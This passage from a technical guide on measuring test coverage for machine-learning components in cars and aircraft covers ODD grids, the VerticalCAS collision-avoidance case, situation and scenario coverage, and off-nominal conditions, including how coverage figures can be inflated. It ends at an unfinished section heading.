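Twelve cells fall short of the plan:

| Cells | Number of cells | Samples in each |
|---|---|---|
| Snow at night | 6 | 0 |
| Fog at dusk | 4 | 11 to 25 |
| Rain at night, partly hidden, beyond 20 m | 2 | 17 and 22 |

The most direct remedy is to run more tests. The two rain cells need 13 and 8 more samples, which the team can collect on a test track with sprinklers. This would raise coverage to 56 of 66 cells, or 84.8%.

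Adding tests also changes the distribution of the data. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, first check whether the data follow the expected distribution and then look for missing combinations. They choose this order because data added to correct the distribution would invalidate an earlier check of the combinations. Data added to cover a rare combination can also distort the distribution, so a team that needs both properties should repeat both checks after each round of additions.

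Hawkins and colleagues accept a written rationale when a test is too dangerous or expensive to run, such as one with a young child crossing in front of a fast car. They illustrate a systematic check with a detector for 43 types of road sign. Combining these with seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight levels of occlusion gives 16,856 combinations. The check might reveal that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, and the team would then have to explain why this does not undermine the safety argument.

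In the example, the team justifies the gap for fog at dusk by writing that the detector met its requirement in fog by day and at night, and that dusk light lies between the two. A reviewer could object that a low sun in fog produces glare that doesn't occur by day or at night. If the team can't answer that objection, it needs more tests. Even if the reviewer accepts the rationale, the four cells still fall short of the plan, so the report should list them as accepted gaps rather than covered cells.

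The team still has no data for snow at night. It could narrow the ODD so that the car does not use the detector in those conditions, though a narrower ODD makes the product less useful. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, written at NASA for aviation, Agogino and colleagues (2024) note that collecting data may be infeasible for some combinations of conditions. They recommend dividing the ODD into parts and analysing how each contributes to hazards, which can lead to limits on where the component may be used. SMIRK's developers started with a very narrow ODD so that they could complete a safety case. It covers straight rural roads in clear daytime weather, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

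The team also needs a runtime restriction, because a new ODD does not by itself stop the car from driving into a snowstorm after dark. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, developers have verified a pedestrian detector only for daylight, so the car measures the light level and hands control back to the driver when the light is too low. To apply the same restriction to snow at night, the car would also have to detect snow early enough for the driver to take over.

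Runtime restrictions can also have gaps. SMIRK includes a second network that rejects images unlike the training data, but it was so unreliable at close range that the developers switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Tests of a runtime restriction therefore need a coverage plan too.

Snow at night is now outside the ODD, so the second version of the plan has 60 cells, of which 56 (93.3%) meet the standard. These are the same 60 cells that gave the false 100%, but the smaller denominator is legitimate this time because the car no longer relies on the detector in the six excluded cells. The report should give both results, 54 of 66 under the first version and 56 of 60 under the second, and state that the difference comes from 21 new samples and a narrower ODD.

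### How reports mislead

Changing the denominator after testing is the simplest way to improve a coverage figure, and it need not be dishonest. The developers in AIST's trial dropped "heat haze" from their list of weather types because BDD100K had no images of it, and added that it was very unlikely to occur. *SafePlanner* (2026) tested the software that plans the car's behaviour in Baidu's Apollo driving system, and covered 83.63% of functions and 63.22% of decisions after excluding unreachable code, code that runs only in other configurations, and "untested scenarios outside our defined scope". The last exclusion is sound only if the testers defined the scope before testing. A reviewer can detect a changed denominator by comparing the one in the report with the one in the plan. Other signs are exclusions dated after the first test, and reasons based on the data ("no images available") rather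 than on real-world conditions.

The minimum number of samples can change in the same way. AIST advises setting this threshold after examining how the data are distributed, and its developers chose 100 images. If the team in the pedestrian example had chosen a minimum of 10 after seeing its results, coverage would have risen from 81.8% to 90.9%.

Merging bins can hide gaps. If the team combines dusk and night into "low light", the number of cells after the fog exclusion falls from 66 to 44. Samples of snow at dusk then fill the gap for snow at night, fog at night fills the gap for fog at dusk, and rain at dusk fills the gap for rain at night. Coverage rises from 81.8% to 100% without any new tests. If the report has fewer or wider categories than the plan, the reviewer should ask for the counts in the original bins. Merging can be legitimate if it happens before testing. Stefani and colleagues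 allow it to keep the number of combinations manageable, but suggest temporarily splitting the merged ranges again to check that no new safety-critical behaviour appears.

A valid run counts towards coverage even if the detector misses the pedestrian, just as *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) counts a robot's failed attempts to withdraw a needle. But if the camera stopped recording or the dummy fell over before the car arrived, the run is invalid and should not count. A reviewer should compare the number of runs in the log with the number in the coverage report. If they are equal after months of testing on a track, the team has probably counted invalid runs. A team can also make the opposite error and discard inconvenient failures as invalid, in which case the detector will have missed the pedestrian in an unusually high share of the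 discarded runs.

Pooling simulated and real tests can make a cell look much better tested than it is. A cell with 28 simulated samples and two real ones meets a planned total of 30 but provides little evidence about performance with the real camera. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a robot mapping its surroundings can perform very differently in a simulator and in a real room, partly because simulators often handle sensor noise, such as stray laser reflections, poorly. The University of York accepts tests in simulation, on the real system or in a mix of the two, so the fault lies in reporting a single total with no breakdown by source, not in mixing the tests. Reviewers should be especially suspicious if the rarest conditions have the most regular counts, such as exactly 30 samples in every fog cell, because a script can easily produce those. SMIRK avoids the problem because its safety case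 covers only safety in the simulator.

Coverage results can also be out of date because the model has been retrained. The images still show the same conditions, so the table of cells looks valid, but the tests ran on the previous model. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment process, including integration tests, for every update of the component. The Safety Critical Systems Club wants appropriate tests for each variant of an algorithm and suggests that later versions may count as variants. The team can usually run the same images through the new model, except any it used for retraining. If ten of the 30 images in a cell went into the new training set, only 20 still count, and the cell falls below the planned number. A reviewer should check that the model version in the test log matches the release, that the tests ran after the last training run, and that no test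 image appears in the new training data.

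## Covering the operational design domain

The carmaker's plan listed four conditions for the pedestrian detector, each already divided into a few levels. Real ODDs seldom come in that form. They mix numbers, categories and prohibitions, and some of their attributes never reach the learned component. A team has to turn the ODD into a finite list of cells before it can measure how much of it the tests cover.

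### From a written domain to a list of cells

Werner writes a system's operating conditions as a table, in a format based on the road-vehicle standard ISO 34503. Each row names an attribute, gives its values and marks them as included or excluded. For PYCASX, an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system, one row includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and another excludes adverse weather. Although the table lists attributes one at a time, the developers commit to a system that works in every combination of included values. Using the format also means assuming that any attribute missing from the table has no effect on the system, and the team has to check that assumption.

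The learned component may receive these attributes in a different form. The part of PYCASX that gives vertical advice needs only the difference between the two aircraft's altitudes, so two ranges of absolute altitude become one range of relative altitude. Werner's table for the component also lists each attribute's expected distribution and the sensor that supplies it.

Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), get from such a specification to a coverage result in six steps:

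1. Group parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation.
2. Work out which parameters depend on each other.
3. Use these dependencies to remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety.
4. Divide each remaining parameter into bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more for safety.
5. Check which cells the executed scenarios reached.
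6. List the missing cells and turn them into new scenarios.

Grouping comes first because it changes which parameters exist. In the second step, a dependency that follows from physics can rule out combinations. When a dependency is only statistical, as when heavy rain usually comes with poor light, every combination remains possible, and a model of the dependency mainly helps the team decide which missing cells to test first. The model shortens the list of combinations to test only if the certification authority lets the team leave out very unlikely ones.

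The method needs parameters with a natural order. A team can replace "morning" and "evening" with ranges of light level, for example, but purely categorical parameters need separate treatment.

If B₁ is the set of bins for the first parameter, B₂ for the second, and so on, the full grid contains every combination:

B = B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ

The reduced grid, B_reduced, contains the cells of B that satisfy all the constraints. Coverage is then

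r = (number of cells in B_reduced that the tests reached) ÷ (number of cells in B_reduced)

Stefani and colleagues accept only r = 1.

### VerticalCAS, from 55 million states to 76,416

The VerticalCAS study applies this method to the five variables of the collision-avoidance system. Grouping was unnecessary with so few. The bins were as follows, where the intruder is the other aircraft:

| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
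|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine advisories | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying the bin counts gives 55,296,000 states. Stefani and colleagues then reduced two variables to a single bin each. They held the intruder's vertical rate fixed in their scenarios, and they argued that the previous advisory keeps the system's advice consistent from one second to the next and does not describe the geometry of the encounter. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

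The first constraint is the altitude limit that served earlier as an example of a justified exclusion. It adds the 100-foot conflict threshold to the 53.3 feet per second that an aircraft can climb or descend, and stops at 1,500 feet, the edge of the ODD:

h_max(t) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3t)

The limit reaches this edge when 53.3t = 1,400, at t = 26.25 seconds. For larger t, a conflict is possible from any altitude in the ODD, so the constraint removes nothing.

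The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, for instance when the intruder is above and one's own aircraft is descending.

Applying both rules to the centre of each cell reproduces the published total exactly. The altitude limit leaves 4,776 of the 6,000 combinations of altitude and time. For each of these, the second rule leaves 16 of the 32 bins for own vertical rate, which gives 4,776 × 16 = 76,416 cells. The second rule removes about twice as many cells as the first.

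To measure coverage, Stefani and colleagues used 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, which nobody had designed to cover the ODD.

| Grid | Cells required | Cells reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the constraints | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After the constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The cells that the data reached contain about 300 rows each on average, so the volume of data was no guide to how little of the grid it covered. The list of missing cells has 74,415 entries. A test engineer can see from it, for example, that no scenario had an intruder 600 feet above with 20 seconds left and one's own aircraft climbing fast, and can then simulate that encounter. Covering the missing cells requires far fewer new scenarios than there are cells, because an encounter passes through a new cell roughly every second. It still requires at least about 1,600, because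 every one-second bin beyond 26 seconds has 1,600 required cells.

### Did the reduction lose anything that matters for safety?

Stefani and colleagues report that their method shrinks the grid by about 60% "while preserving all safety-relevant combinations". That figure covers only the 115,584 cells that the two constraints removed. The earlier decision to give two variables one bin each removed more than 55 million states, or 99.7% of the total, and is less well justified.

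The previous advisory can determine which neural network runs. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), who introduced the open-source VerticalCAS, trained a separate network for each of the nine previous advisories. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did the same in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. In such systems, each cell of the reduced grid combines nine states, each handled by a different network. A test set could therefore reach 100% coverage of the grid while testing only one of the nine networks.

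The previous advisory can also affect how the encounter unfolds. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) models VerticalCAS with the aircraft still following the previous advisory while the pilot reacts to the new one. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot respond up to three seconds late, they could no longer rule out conflicts in many encounters. The system might advise a descent while the pilot was still climbing on older advice, then reverse that advice once the aircraft had passed above the intruder. Preventing repeated reversals solved the problem. A grid without the previous advisory cannot show whether any test included such a sequence.

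Fixing the intruder's vertical rate is easier to defend, provided that the ODD is limited to that rate. Julian and Kochenderfer studied only intruders in level flight and removed the intruder's vertical rate from their networks' inputs, so a single bin for that rate would fit their version. Christensen and colleagues kept it as an input with 39 values, and Werner's specification for PYCASX includes intruder rates of up to 5,000 feet per minute in either direction. In the VerticalCAS study, the declared ODD includes climbing and descending intruders, but the coverage figure applies only to level ones. The data cover at most 0.11% of all 55,296,000 states, even if each of the 6,455 cells contained all nine previous advisories.

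The rule about diverging aircraft fails in two ways. First, it removes some encounters that are already conflicts. Suppose the intruder is 45 feet above one's own aircraft, which is descending at 100 feet per minute, and 5 seconds remain. The aircraft are moving apart, but they will pass only 53 feet apart vertically. If neither aircraft manoeuvres, 474 of the excluded cells lead to a conflict in this way when calculated from the cell's centre.

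The rule also assumes that the system gives good advice, which is what the tests should check. Suppose an intruder is 200 feet above an aircraft that is descending at 500 feet per minute, 12 seconds before the two pass. Without any advisory, they pass 300 feet apart. If a faulty network advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot responds at once with the gentlest acceleration in Julian and Kochenderfer's model, the aircraft climbs 233 feet and passes 33 feet above the intruder. Christensen and colleagues themselves warn that an incorrect advisory could steer the pilot towards the intruder. A needless advisory can do this kind of harm in diverging encounters, so the grid should include them.

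The altitude limit is much sounder, since it follows from the aircraft's maximum rate and does not depend on what the system advises. But applying it only to the centre of each cell can exclude cells where a conflict is possible. For example, the cell from 120 to 150 feet in the last second before closest approach has its centre at 135 feet and half a second, just outside the limit, but a conflict is physically possible from 140 feet with 0.9 seconds left. If the study applied the limit to centres, as the matching total suggests, it excluded this cell. Keeping every cell that touches the permitted region would avoid the problem with little extra work.

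Bin width causes a similar problem in the remaining cells. Each vertical-rate bin is 200 feet per minute wide, so over 30 seconds, two aircraft at opposite ends of a bin end up 100 feet apart, a distance equal to the conflict threshold. One test in a cell may therefore be a clear miss while another point in the same cell is a conflict. Julian and Kochenderfer used narrower altitude cells near the intruder's altitude for this reason, but Stefani and colleagues kept all bins equal for their demonstration.

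Teams can also check a small network without shrinking the grid so much. Julian and Kochenderfer divided altitude, own vertical rate and time into 653,600 cells and used a verification tool to compute which advisories each of the nine networks could give anywhere inside each cell. This took 5.54 hours of processor time. Christensen and colleagues compared each of their nine networks with the table it had learned from at all 4,053,465 points of the table's grid, and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. The first guarantee holds only for limited accelerations and the second only at the grid points, but both are much stronger than one test per cell. They are possible because the networks are small and a table gives the right answer for every state, neither of which is true of a pedestrian detector.

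### Alternatives to a grid

A grid with ten bins per parameter has 100,000 cells for five parameters and 10 billion for ten. Researchers have therefore tried measures that do not require listing every cell. Stefani and colleagues review several of these measures, each of which can be misleading in a different way.

| Method | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Share of cells with at least one test | Grows exponentially, and one test stands for a whole cell |
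| Clustering | Groups of similar scenarios | Produces no group where there are no data |
| Convex hull | Space inside the outermost tests | Ignores gaps in the interior |
| Hyperspheres | Space within a set distance of a test | Depends on the distance chosen, and can exceed 100% |
| Density estimate | How thickly tests lie around each point | Smoothing can hide a gap |

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like a rubber band around pins on a board. If four tests are placed at the corners of the rectangle formed by altitude and time in the VerticalCAS grid, their hull fills the rectangle and coverage is 100%, even though the tests reach only 4 of 6,000 grid cells (0.07%). The hull is still useful for checking whether the tests extend to the limits of the ODD, but it becomes hard to compute with many parameters.

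Hypersphere coverage is the space filled by balls of a chosen radius around the tests. If both axes of the rectangle run from 0 to 1, circles with a radius of 0.1 around the four corner tests have a total area equal to 12.6% of the rectangle. With a radius of 0.5, the total is 314%, because three quarters of each circle lies outside the rectangle. Counting only the area inside gives 79%, which is still far too high for four tests. The tester cannot work out the right radius from the data. It should be the distance over which the component behaves in the same way, which the tester usually does not know.

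A density estimate spreads each test into a smooth hump and adds the humps together. Hirschle and colleagues, whose comparison Stefani and colleagues cite, prefer it for finding thinly tested regions because it works better with many parameters. The width of the humps causes a problem similar to the one caused by the radius of the balls. Suppose half the tests have the intruder 300 feet above and half have it 300 feet below. With bell-shaped humps whose standard deviation is 300 feet, the estimated density is highest at zero, where the aircraft are level with each other. This is the most dangerous part of the range, and it would look the best tested even though nobody has run a test there.

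Weissensteiner and colleagues used clustering to reduce the number of scenarios that an automated car must go through, by running one scenario to represent several similar ones. Stefani and colleagues object that the method does not account for complex interactions between parameters. Another problem is that a team can group the scenarios it already has, test one from each group, and reach 100% coverage without learning anything about conditions that are absent from the data.

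A grid is very useful for checking a claim of complete coverage because a reviewer can point to any empty cell. When the grid is too large, a density estimate, preferably computed with several bandwidths, can help the team decide where to look next. However, a high density does not replace a list of what the tests reached.

### Situations on the road

Many encounters do not fit into a fixed set of numbers, because a junction, for example, may have any number of road users, each with its own route. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed that testers of an autonomous robot should count the kinds of situation it has faced. They argued that other coverage measures can miss circumstances that nobody designed for. In one of their examples, a delivery robot leaves an icy road to avoid a crash and skids towards a group of children, because it treats the snow on the verge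 as grass. Neither the code nor the requirements deal with snow, so full coverage of both would not reveal the problem.

A useful measure must let the tester calculate a percentage and reach 100% in practice. "All possible road maps" meets neither condition, so the tester has to simplify. Alexander and colleagues let roads leave a junction only to the north, south, east or west. Each direction either has a road or does not, which gives 15 shapes once the junction with no roads is left out. They also list four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, heavy goods vehicles and pedestrians. Covering the shapes and road users separately gives 19 items, while covering every combination of the two gives 60.

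Tests that cover all 60 items can still miss a fault. Suppose the car's software does not account for the length of other vehicles, so the car turns at the same time as a lorry whose rear swings across its path. The fault appears only if the two vehicles approach from particular directions at particular speeds. None of the 60 items specifies direction or speed, so a test in which the lorry goes straight ahead covers the same item. Alexander and colleagues call the assumption behind each item a uniformity hypothesis, meaning that the system will behave in the same way, or at least fail in the same way, in every situation the item covers. They want testers to support this hypothesis with a theory, which might draw on past accidents or on a model of how the robot makes decisions.

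The result also depends on when the tester marks a situation as covered. Before a run, the tester can see only that the map contains a crossroads and a lorry, and the car may never meet the lorry there. Alexander and colleagues prefer to record coverage during the run, and to mark the situation as covered only when the car has to respond to the lorry at the crossroads. Testers should report which method they used, since marking coverage before the run can count encounters that never happened.

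Terminology varies. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes a situation, the arrangement before a simulation starts, from a scenario, which develops over time.

### Do tests that cover more situations find more faults?

Two experiments suggest that the connection is weak, at least for simple driving software. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, put seven faults into a simulated car that had to drive to a target on a randomly generated map. They described each map by the target's distance from the previous junction, the nearest obstacle and the car's starting point. Dividing each distance into six levels gave 216 cells. One method generated 20,000 maps, ran only those that filled a new cell, and covered about 80% of the cells. The other ran random maps for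 the same computing time and covered 36%.

Both methods found all seven faults. The maps chosen for coverage revealed slightly more faults each, 5.05 on average against 4.50. In a further set of runs with coverage between about 38% and 68%, coverage accounted for only 17% of the variation in how many runs exposed a fault. The advantage was largest for two faults that appear only when the car overtakes. The coverage measure did not include overtaking, but it required some long journeys, which involve more overtaking.

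The experiment was a weak test of the idea. Hawkins and Alexander chose the faults that were easiest to detect, because the car had an accident in about a third of runs even without a fault. Better coverage cannot reveal more faults when random tests already find them all.

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a more realistic simulator, CARLA. In each run, a car with a camera and a neural network met another vehicle at a T-junction, with one of 12 combinations of routes and varying weather. Their coverage-based method was more likely to choose conditions that had appeared less often in earlier runs. They ran 100 simulations with each method, repeated them with each of three faults, and counted the additional collisions.

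| Fault | Additional collisions, random tests | Additional collisions, coverage-based tests |
|---|---|---|
| Requires 95% confidence to recognise a vehicle | 39 | 28 |
| Reacts only to vehicles in the exact centre of the image | 24 | 21 |
| Reacts only at very short distance | 10 | 7 |

The random tests did better for every fault. Tahir and Alexander see the benefit of coverage in measuring the failure rate for each arrangement. Under random selection, some arrangements were run so rarely that a few collisions produced a failure rate of 100%. The coverage-based method spread its runs fairly evenly, at about eight per arrangement. That is still too few for a precise rate, but it lets developers compare arrangements and look for why some are worse. On this evidence, a team should use situation coverage to show where it has tested, and should not cite high coverage as a sign that few faults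 remain.

### Scenarios from recorded traffic

Developers of automated cars often take their scenarios from recordings of real traffic. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, ask about coverage of the ODD and coverage of the recordings, two questions that a coverage report must keep separate. They tested their measures on HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. They treated more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the car under test (the "ego vehicle") and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as "cut-in in front of ego vehicle".

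For the first question, they attach tags to the scenarios, such as "truck" or "changing lane left", and count how many scenarios in each category have each tag. If L is the set of tags, C the set of categories and N(l, c) the number of scenarios in category c with tag l, then

coverage(n) = [sum over all l and c of min(n, N(l, c))] ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

The team wants n scenarios for each pair. If n is 10, a pair with three scenarios contributes three tenths of its share. Scenarios beyond n add nothing, so extra scenarios for common situations cannot make up for a shortage of rare ones.

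The 18 tags and ten categories form 180 pairs. Coverage was 100% when each pair required 10 scenarios (n = 10). For n = 100, coverage calculated from the published counts was 96.6%, and nine pairs had too few scenarios. The rarest pair, with 12 scenarios, was a lane change with a vehicle behind while another vehicle nearby moved to the right. The formula gives partial credit for the nine pairs with too few scenarios, so a team that wants to know how many pairs meet its standard should also report the share that have all the required scenarios, which here is 171 of 180, or 95%.

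The 18 tags cover only the type, position and movement of nearby vehicles, not weather, light or the road surface. The 100% therefore indicates good coverage of how vehicles move around one another on these motorways, but it does not measure coverage of rain or darkness. De Gelder and colleagues say that the tags should come from the ODD description. A team that takes them from the recordings instead repeats the mistake of choosing the denominator after testing.

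The simplest measure for the second question is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no nearby vehicle was doing anything covered by the ten categories, or there was no other vehicle. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle in front would raise the figure to 100%. Replacing all ten categories with "driving on a motorway" would also raise it to 100%, but that category would be useless for designing tests. False detections by the software raise the figure too. A reviewer should therefore look at how specific the categories are and check a sample of the detections.

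Counting moments can also hide vehicles that matter, because one scenario is enough to cover a moment in which five other vehicles are nearby. De Gelder and colleagues therefore also count the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in some scenario. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, this share reached 100% only within 10 metres. At 15 metres, the scenarios missed some vehicles in traffic jams that were in front of the one the ego vehicle was following. These vehicles would need their own scenario category if the system under test looks further ahead to anticipate braking, but may not if it brakes only for the vehicle directly ahead.

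Adding rare categories covers more of the recordings but creates pairs of tag and category with very few scenarios, which lowers tag coverage. Pooling recordings from several organisations can help fill those pairs. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes SUNRISE, a European project that lets users search several scenario databases as if they were one, and SYNERGIES, a related project that is developing measures of the databases' coverage.

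If a kind of scenario has no category or tag, collecting more recordings does not help. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) criticises tag-based coverage because experts choose the tags and cannot tag what they have not thought of. Clustering is more useful for finding missing categories than for measuring coverage, because a group of recorded scenarios that matches no existing category may be a new type.

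The same paper describes a statistical approach by Hauer and colleagues, who treat recorded scenarios as draws from an urn. They suppose that one further category exists with a certain probability, and calculate how many scenarios a team must collect to be confident that it has seen every category. If the unknown category makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, and the recordings are independent of one another, about 3,000 scenarios give a 95% chance of including it. A category that makes up one in a million would probably be missing from a collection of that size.

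## Covering faults, rare events and other off-nominal conditions

All 66 cells in the pedestrian detector's plan describe a working car inside its ODD. The separate list of off-nominal conditions is harder to write, and many of its tests have a pass criterion other than finding the pedestrian.

### Four kinds of off-nominal condition

Internal faults, such as frames lost between the camera and the detector, arise in the system itself. Rare hazardous events, such as a person lying in the road, happen inside the ODD while the system works normally. The car departs from the ODD when it meets conditions it was not designed for, such as a hailstorm. Hostile inputs come from people trying to make the system fail, for instance by shining a laser into the camera.

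Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, define four sets of inputs that help to place these conditions:

- The input domain contains everything the model can accept.
- The operational domain contains the inputs it may receive in its intended use.
- The failure domain contains the inputs it may receive when something else in the system fails.
- The adversarial domain contains the inputs it may receive under attack.

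The input domain is far too large to cover. For greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, it contains 256^65,536 images, a number with nearly 158,000 digits. The other three sets are small parts of it, and they can overlap. For example, an all-white frame might come from fog, a stuck exposure setting or a laser, so testers should record what caused the frame as well as how it looks.

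Departures from the ODD have no separate domain. They fall inside the input domain but outside the operational domain, and they need not involve a failure or an attack. A team that drew its off-nominal conditions only from the failure and adversarial domains would miss a hailstorm outside the ODD. It would also miss a person lying in the road, a case that belongs to the operational domain.

Road-vehicle standards divide the same conditions by cause. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards caused by gaps in the specification or limits in the technology when nothing has broken. It excludes attacks, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers.

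| Kind of condition | Example | Set of inputs | Main standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fault | Lost frames | Failure domain | ISO 26262 |
| Rare event inside the ODD | Person lying in the road | Operational domain | ISO 21448 |
| Departure from the ODD | Hail | Rest of the input domain | ISO 21448 |
| Hostile input | Laser aimed at the camera | Adversarial domain | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The Safety Critical Systems Club lists poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained networks and compromised software libraries as threats from attackers, alongside hostile images. Showing the detector hostile images does not test for the other three.

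### Rain on the lens

Authors disagree about where nominal conditions end. Ashmore and colleagues place a cracked lens in the failure domain because it is a state of the system, and a fly on the lens in the operational domain because it comes from the environment. By the same rule, raindrops on the lens are operational.

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) counts raindrops on the lens as a fault. It distinguishes active faults, caused by damage to the sensor, from passive faults, caused by the sensor's surroundings. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) also uses "fault" for interference from the environment, but adds that such interference is not a fault in ISO's strict sense and assigns it to ISO 21448.

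The choice of terms matters little, except that it can move an item from one list to another. The carmaker's nominal plan includes rain, but the team could fill the rain cells with images taken through a clean, dry lens. If the weather testers and the fault testers each expect the other group to cover drops on the lens, nobody will test them. The plan therefore needs a written rule for sorting items. In this example, rain in the air stays on the nominal list, and anything that degrades the image at the camera goes on the off-nominal list, whatever its cause.

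### A list with no natural end

The team can derive its nominal cells from the ODD, but no document lists everything that can go wrong. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that engineers can analyse only the aspects of the outside environment they can imagine. Attacks raise the same difficulty, because testers can try known attacks and malformed inputs but not attacks that nobody has invented yet.

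A list of off-nominal conditions is harder to check for completeness than a list of nominal cells, because a reviewer can compare the nominal cells with the operational design domain (ODD). The nominal list can still be incomplete. Ashmore and colleagues describe completeness as an open challenge for the operational domain too, since an ODD can leave out an attribute that matters.

Without such a reference, a short off-nominal list produces a better percentage than a long one. A team that thinks of five conditions and tests them all gets 100%. The carmaker's team lists 12 and tests seven, which is 58.3%, although it has tested more conditions. If it then discovers three more conditions, its coverage falls to 7 of 15, or 46.7%, although it has lost no evidence. Such additions are normal. *Workflows for safety engineers*, from ASAM, an association that publishes standards for automotive simulation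 and testing, includes a workflow for deriving new hazards from simulation runs. Before looking at the percentage, a reviewer should therefore ask how the team built its list.

Even full coverage of a good list of off-nominal conditions supports only part of the safety argument. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the driving function behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones. Off-nominal coverage is evidence for the claim about known scenarios. Evidence about unknown ones has to come from other work such as long-term road tests and monitoring of vehicles in use, both of which ISO includes among its measures.

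### Where the items come from

Hazard analysis starts with what the component might do wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply a set of guidewords to each part of a design to identify possible deviations. They can do this before choosing a camera. For a perception component, Hawkins and colleagues interpret "less" as detecting fewer objects than are present and "part of" as detecting only part of an object. They suggest adding the guidewords "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The team then asks what could cause each deviation. Intermittent detection of a pedestrian, for example, might result from lost frames or from the person walking behind railings.

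In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. Tian and colleagues used it to derive 16 types of camera fault, seven active and nine passive. The active ones include a broken lens, dirt inside the camera body and a camera knocked out of position by a bumpy road. FMEA is more specific than HAZOP, but it finds only failures that engineers can foresee for the parts they examine.

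ISO 21448 adds triggering conditions, which are specific conditions of a scenario that set off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle. ISO calls a condition a potential triggering condition until someone has shown that it has such an effect.

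ISO also counts some misuse, such as a driver switching the system on outside its ODD, as a potential triggering condition. A driver falling asleep belongs instead in tests of the handover to the driver, because sleep prevents the driver from correcting a missed detection but cannot cause one.

Zhu, Philipp and Howar (2025), in *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Vehicles*, turn triggering conditions, such as a hidden traffic sign, into simulated scenarios. Finding the conditions is harder, and Wan (2025) writes in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* that no mature method exists for identifying them systematically.

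Incident records can supply conditions that an analysis missed. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid describe the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian and lost information about where the pedestrian was heading. "Person pushing a bicycle across the road" is therefore a sensible condition to test for any pedestrian detector. But incident records contain only events that have already happened and been reported.

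Ryan and McDermid also warn against relying on human ideas of difficulty. Fog and rain are hard for people but need not be equally hard for a model. A model can also fail where no person would, as when one detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. Ryan and McDermid propose probing the model to find where it works, though they are unsure how feasible this is. Distance from the training data may offer some clues.

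### Selecting tests by the defects they might reveal

A team can also start from types of defect. In ordinary software, division by zero is a defect class, and a defect model describes the inputs that would cause it. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, adapt the idea to learned components in four steps:

1. Choose a measure of the test data, or a method for extending it, and identify the defect class that it addresses.
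2. Measure the data and add more if the result is below the target.
3. Check whether the model performs worse on the new data.
4. If useful, repeat the process with another measure.

One of Sahu and Carlan's case studies is a component that marks railway track in images. The data's labels could be paired in 714 ways, and the test images covered 712 of these pairs, or 99.7%. The weather labels included sun, rain and cloud, but not fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the score for how well the marked areas matched the true ones fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. In another case study, a stop-sign detector missed 3.33% of signs in the original images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow.

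The step that checks for worse performance needs care because it is easy to make a model perform badly. Random noise reduced the rail score to less than 5%, but this matters for safety only if a real camera could produce that much noise. Sahu and Carlan say that testers should check whether artificial attacks could occur in the ODD, and the same check makes sense for every generated condition.

Keeping only difficult tests can also distort the coverage record. If the model performs well on images taken through a wet lens, a team looking for defects may discard them, but the coverage report should still list the wet lens as a tested condition.

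### Counting injected faults

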